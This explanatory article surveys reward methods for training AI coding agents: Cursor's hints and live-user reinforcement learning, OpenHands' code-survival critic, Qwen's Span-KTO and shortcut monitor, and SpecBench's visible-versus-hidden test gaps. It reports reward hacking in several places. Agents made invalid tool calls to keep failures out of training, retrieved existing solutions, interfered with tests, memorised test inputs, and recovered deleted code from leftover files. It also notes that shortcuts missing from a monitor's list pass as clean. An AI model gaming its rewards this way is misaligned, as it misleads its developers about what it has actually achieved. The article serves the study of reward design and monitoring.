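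For the table, this is about 1.70, and it would be zero if the columns matched. The ordinary reward for the whole attempt still applies.

The hint identifies the faulty call and shows which alternatives are better, so the training method doesn't need to estimate how much the call affected the result. But somebody or something has to find the faulty turn and write a useful hint. This is easy when the software returns an error message but much harder when the mistake is a poor design choice, given that the students in LongRCA Bench chose the same faulty step in only 40% of pairs. The hint also can't teach the model anything it still can't do after reading the hint.

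Cursor used the method for a range of behaviors, from coding style to communication, but didn't explain how it found the turns or wrote the hints, and it published no separate result for the method. Composer 2.5 also trained on harder tasks and on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, so its better scores can't be credited to the hints. Outside tests don't isolate the effect of the hints either. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents, which evaluates the whole product.

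### Rewards from live users

Cursor has also trained Composer on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before releasing the next version.

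Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. A live comparison is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, but Cursor didn't publish the number of users or a margin of error.

The measures are also close to what the model was trained to improve, so they could rise without the model doing better work. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose an agent makes 80 safe edits, of which 90% survive, and 20 risky ones, of which 40% survive, so that 80% survive overall. If the agent replaces half of the risky edits with questions, the overall share rises to about 84%, even though the agent has done less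 work. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

Cursor had earlier discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of training. Cursor closed this loophole by counting such calls as negative examples.

Most interactions were short enough for users to respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a complete result. Longer tasks would also disrupt the five-hour cycle, which is meant to let the model learn from its own recent behavior. If an agent works for ten hours, Cursor may have deployed two newer versions of the model before anyone sees the outcome.

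### Whether the code survives

OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, has trained a critic with slower signals from real work. Unlike SWE-RM, which learned from test results, this critic learned partly from what developers did with the agent's code. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides each conversation into segments that start with a user's request and end when the agent declares the work finished.

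One signal is whether the project accepted the code change to which the segment contributed. Every segment behind an accepted change gets the same label, even if someone later rewrote its code. A more precise signal is code survival:

code survival = the segment's lines that remain in the final accepted change / all lines the segment wrote

If the agent wrote 60 lines in a segment and 45 remain, the segment's survival is 0.75. Survival is a noisy measure of quality because bugs that nobody notices stay in the code, and good code may be deleted because the user changed the plan.

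Only 6% of the 151,837 segments had an acceptance label, and only 4% had a survival label. To learn from the unlabeled segments, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model mark each segment for 24 features, such as misunderstanding the request, testing too little or frustrating the user. o3 had no information about whether the code had survived. They then trained the critic, a four-billion-parameter language model, to predict both the features and the chance of success. The critic takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 seconds for o3.

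On benchmark tasks, attempts with faults such as insufficient testing or incomplete work succeeded 15 to 21 percentage points less often. In real use, the links between the features and success were weaker and less consistent.

The table compares several versions of the critic. The AUC measures how well each version separated successes from failures in real use. The last column shows how often each version picked a successful attempt out of eight, on the 148 of 500 SWE-bench tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

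| What the critic learned from | AUC in real use | Success of chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| Survival labels | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Features, and survival of every line | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Features, and survival of at least half the lines | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Features, and exact share of surviving lines | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The critic trained only on benchmarks did slightly worse than guessing in real use, which is a strong reason to collect training data from the setting where a critic will be used. The headline gain of 15.9 points over random choice is harder to interpret because it covers only 148 tasks, and it amounts to about 4.7 points across the full benchmark. The gain also depends on the form of the survival label, since two of the three versions that used the features were close to guessing in real use.

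The eight attempts came from two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the best critic chose among four attempts by the same model, its gain was 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. When it chose among four attempts from the mixed set, the gain was 14.8 points. These results may come from different sets of tasks, but a likely explanation is that the critic partly learned to recognize the more successful model's style. Recognizing style would not help in reinforcement learning, where all the attempts in a group come from one model.

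OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes how the product stops making new attempts once its critic scores one high enough. In tests, stopping early scored 17.7 points higher than choosing an attempt at random, and took 1.35 attempts on average. But a critic trained only on benchmarks also gained 12.9 points from early stopping, even though it did worse than random when picking from eight attempts. So the early-stopping results are poor evidence of how well a critic judges attempts.

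The only training experiment used the critic to select examples for imitation. The agent solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified before training, 46.2% after training on random segments and 47.8% after training on segments the critic had selected, which is six more bugs out of 500 than before training. It solved 50.4% after training on segments whose code had fully survived, so the real outcomes were more useful than the critic's predictions of them. Wang and colleagues propose using the critic as a reward in reinforcement learning, but they didn't test this.

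Longer episodes would also be a problem. The critic reads at most 64,000 tokens and drops the earliest text first. Segments averaged 38,000 tokens, but in an episode of several hundred thousand, the dropped text could include the user's request.

### Learning from approval and rejection

Alibaba's Qwen Team also learned from real sessions, but without training a reward model. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the team collected 125,528 sessions in which the company's senior engineers used a coding assistant. Each reply from an engineer contains some information about the preceding work. For example, "No, revert it" is a rejection, while moving on to a new request suggests approval. An AI judge labeled each round of work as positive, neutral or negative, and had to quote the words that supported its label.

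With opening requests excluded, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers complained about problems but rarely praised good work. They almost never had two attempts at the same request to compare, so pairwise methods don't suit this kind of data.

The Qwen Team's method, Span-KTO, works with separate approvals and rejections. A span is a stretch of the session with the same label. Its implicit reward measures how much more probable training has made the stretch:

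r = log(probability under the current model) − log(probability under the starting model)

The losses are

positive stretch: −λ₁ × sigmoid(β × (r − z))

negative stretch: −λ₂ × sigmoid(−β × (r − z))

Here z is a running average of r over recent stretches, β sets how sharply the loss responds, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each label. Minimizing the losses makes positive stretches more probable and negative ones less probable. The model learns to imitate neutral stretches.

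The sigmoid flattens, so the push fades once a stretch has become much less probable. With β = 0.1 and z = 0, if training makes every token in a rejected stretch of 1,000 tokens 1% less probable, r falls to about −10 and the push is still 79% as strong as at the start. For a stretch of 10,000 tokens, the same change brings r to about −100, and the push almost vanishes. This protects the model from extreme changes, but one rejection of a very long piece of work would also change each decision only slightly.

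Compared with ordinary imitation of all the recorded work, Span-KTO raised the share of solved tasks from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal software benchmark. It also did best on the three other benchmarks. The Qwen Team reported each method's best checkpoint, which may inflate the scores somewhat. Outsiders can't check the internal benchmark, which may resemble the engineers' sessions more closely than the public benchmarks do.

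A simpler method imitated everything but gave negative stretches less weight. The scores are averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Weight of negative stretches | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1 (same as neutral) | 41.8% |

Discarding the rejected work lowered the agent's score by 4.6 points compared with imitating it. A plausible reason is that rejected responses still contain many competent steps, such as finding the right file and running the right test. PRO-CUA's web agents also learned more when their training included situations from failed attempts. However, the score was lower at a weight of 0.5 than at 0, which suggests that chance accounts for some of these differences.

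The Qwen Team decided against a reward model because it expected the agent to exploit differences between the model's scores and what users wanted. Span-KTO avoids part of that risk because it learns from recorded work, so the agent can't search for new attempts that exploit the judge's errors. But the Qwen Team didn't train a reward model on the same feedback for comparison, so its reason for avoiding one remains untested.

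### More passes, fewer honest ones

In the same work, the Qwen Team trained an agent to fix bugs and rewarded it for passing tests. The team found that the agent increasingly passed them in illegitimate ways, such as looking for an existing solution or interfering with the tests.

The developers had already blocked some of these methods by removing later changes from the projects' histories and cutting off network access where a task didn't need it. Attempts that interfered with the tests passed less often than average, perhaps because agents interfered when they were already stuck. But attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, so training on test results alone would tend to reward retrieving solutions.

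The Qwen Team therefore added a monitor that checks the log of each attempt for a list of suspicious patterns. When it finds one, it reduces the reward for the tokens involved. An AI reviewer regularly examines a sample of recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the developers add any recurring ones to the list.

The table averages results over three versions of SWE-bench. The totals for all passes are the sums of the two rows above them.

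| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The unmonitored agent scores almost eight points higher on tests alone, but 20 points lower once the flagged passes are subtracted. It may have been able to fix some of those bugs honestly, so the monitor may have changed the agent's habits more than its ability.

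The 0.56% is less certain than the drop in total passes because the monitor also supplies the measurements. A pass that used a shortcut not on the list would appear in the table as a clean pass. The regular reviews reduce this risk, but a separate audit of the clean passes would measure it.

AI judges had a similar problem when the task was building web pages. When a judge rated only code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores. The Qwen Team replaced this judge with one that receives a record of the page in use. A model plans a series of clicks and other actions, a browser carries them out, and the judge rates what happened. With this reward, the model scored higher on test tasks and its output stayed about the same length.

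The Qwen Team then used the interactive judge in the full training of Qwen-Max, its flagship model. This is unusually clear evidence that a large commercial run has used an AI judge's scores as a reward. But the judge assesses a single web application, and the team used its evaluator for whole repositories only to filter training data.

### Larger programs, larger gaps

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far passing tests can diverge from working software as programs grow. Their 30 tasks range from a small file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test uses all three in one query. The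 main measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but pass rates on the hidden tests were often much lower. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap averaged roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the software chose which version of the program to improve next. The largest gap was 21 points for programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines, where one program passed every visible test and no hidden one.

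The 90th-percentile gap across runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The trend is loose, since program size explains only about a fifth of the variation. It is also a trend with lines of code rather than hours of work, although the two usually increase together.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that only memorized the test inputs, but an agent that tries in good faith to connect two features and gets it wrong also creates a gap. The distinction matters less to a developer choosing a training reward, because a reward based on the visible tests would treat both programs as successes.

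Giving the agents more time didn't reliably help. In several settings, the worst gaps grew as agents kept revising their programs to pass more visible tests. This happened without any training on the tasks, so training on the same visible tests could well widen the gaps.

### Does every fixed reward wear out?

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as an agent improves, so developers must keep improving the reward too. A reward can stop being effective because the agent learns to exploit it, as with the judge that favored long code, or because the agent succeeds on nearly every task and the rewards no longer distinguish its attempts.

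Cursor's experience supports the practical side of this conclusion. It had to fix its rewards for live users at least twice, and it created harder tasks throughout Composer 2.5's training because the model was solving most of the existing ones. In some of the new tasks, the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a project. Cursor needed monitoring software to notice that the model was recovering information about the deleted code from files left behind.

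The evidence doesn't establish the conclusion as a general law, because the Qwen Team compared an updated monitor with no monitor. A direct test would freeze one copy of the monitor, keep updating another, and check whether the frozen one fails first. The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, which states that no single program can decide a nontrivial question about the behavior of every possible program. But a fixed check can still be adequate for a particular task. For example, a program that checks whether a list is in order and still contains the same items stays just as accurate when a stronger agent does the sorting.

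Stronger agents don't necessarily cheat more. In SpecBench, more capable models had smaller gaps on the same tests. A reward probably becomes unreliable because of how much an agent has trained against that reward's particular errors.

### Training on problems that take many hours

Published descriptions give less detail as the tasks get longer. *Introducing Grok 4.5*, which Cursor published in July 2026, describes a model that Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI. Engineers specified each problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then built and tested the training environment. This suggests that verifiers, possibly including AI judges, supplied much of the reward. Cursor also disclosed that part of its own code had accidentally entered the training data, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

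Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* reports that the developers had Grok 4.5 generate new examples for Grok 4.6 to imitate and used AI models to filter out the bad ones. On longer tasks, they also saw the new model test its own work more often.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, online by November 2026, comes closest to covering tasks that last hours or days. The model's reinforcement learning was "weighted toward problems that take many hours to complete". Grok 4.7 scored 37.6% on a benchmark of terminal tasks lasting several hours, up from 20.3% for Grok 4.6. But it also had a larger base model and a longer training run, so the choice of problems may explain only part of the gain.

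Researchers outside the companies can't easily repeat such a run. *Tev* describes the open collections of training tasks as large but limited to short tasks, with longer ones available only in small evaluation sets. Cursor doesn't specify whether "many hours" refers to an agent's working time or a person's, or whether the rewards came from tests, AI judges, trained reward models or a mixture.
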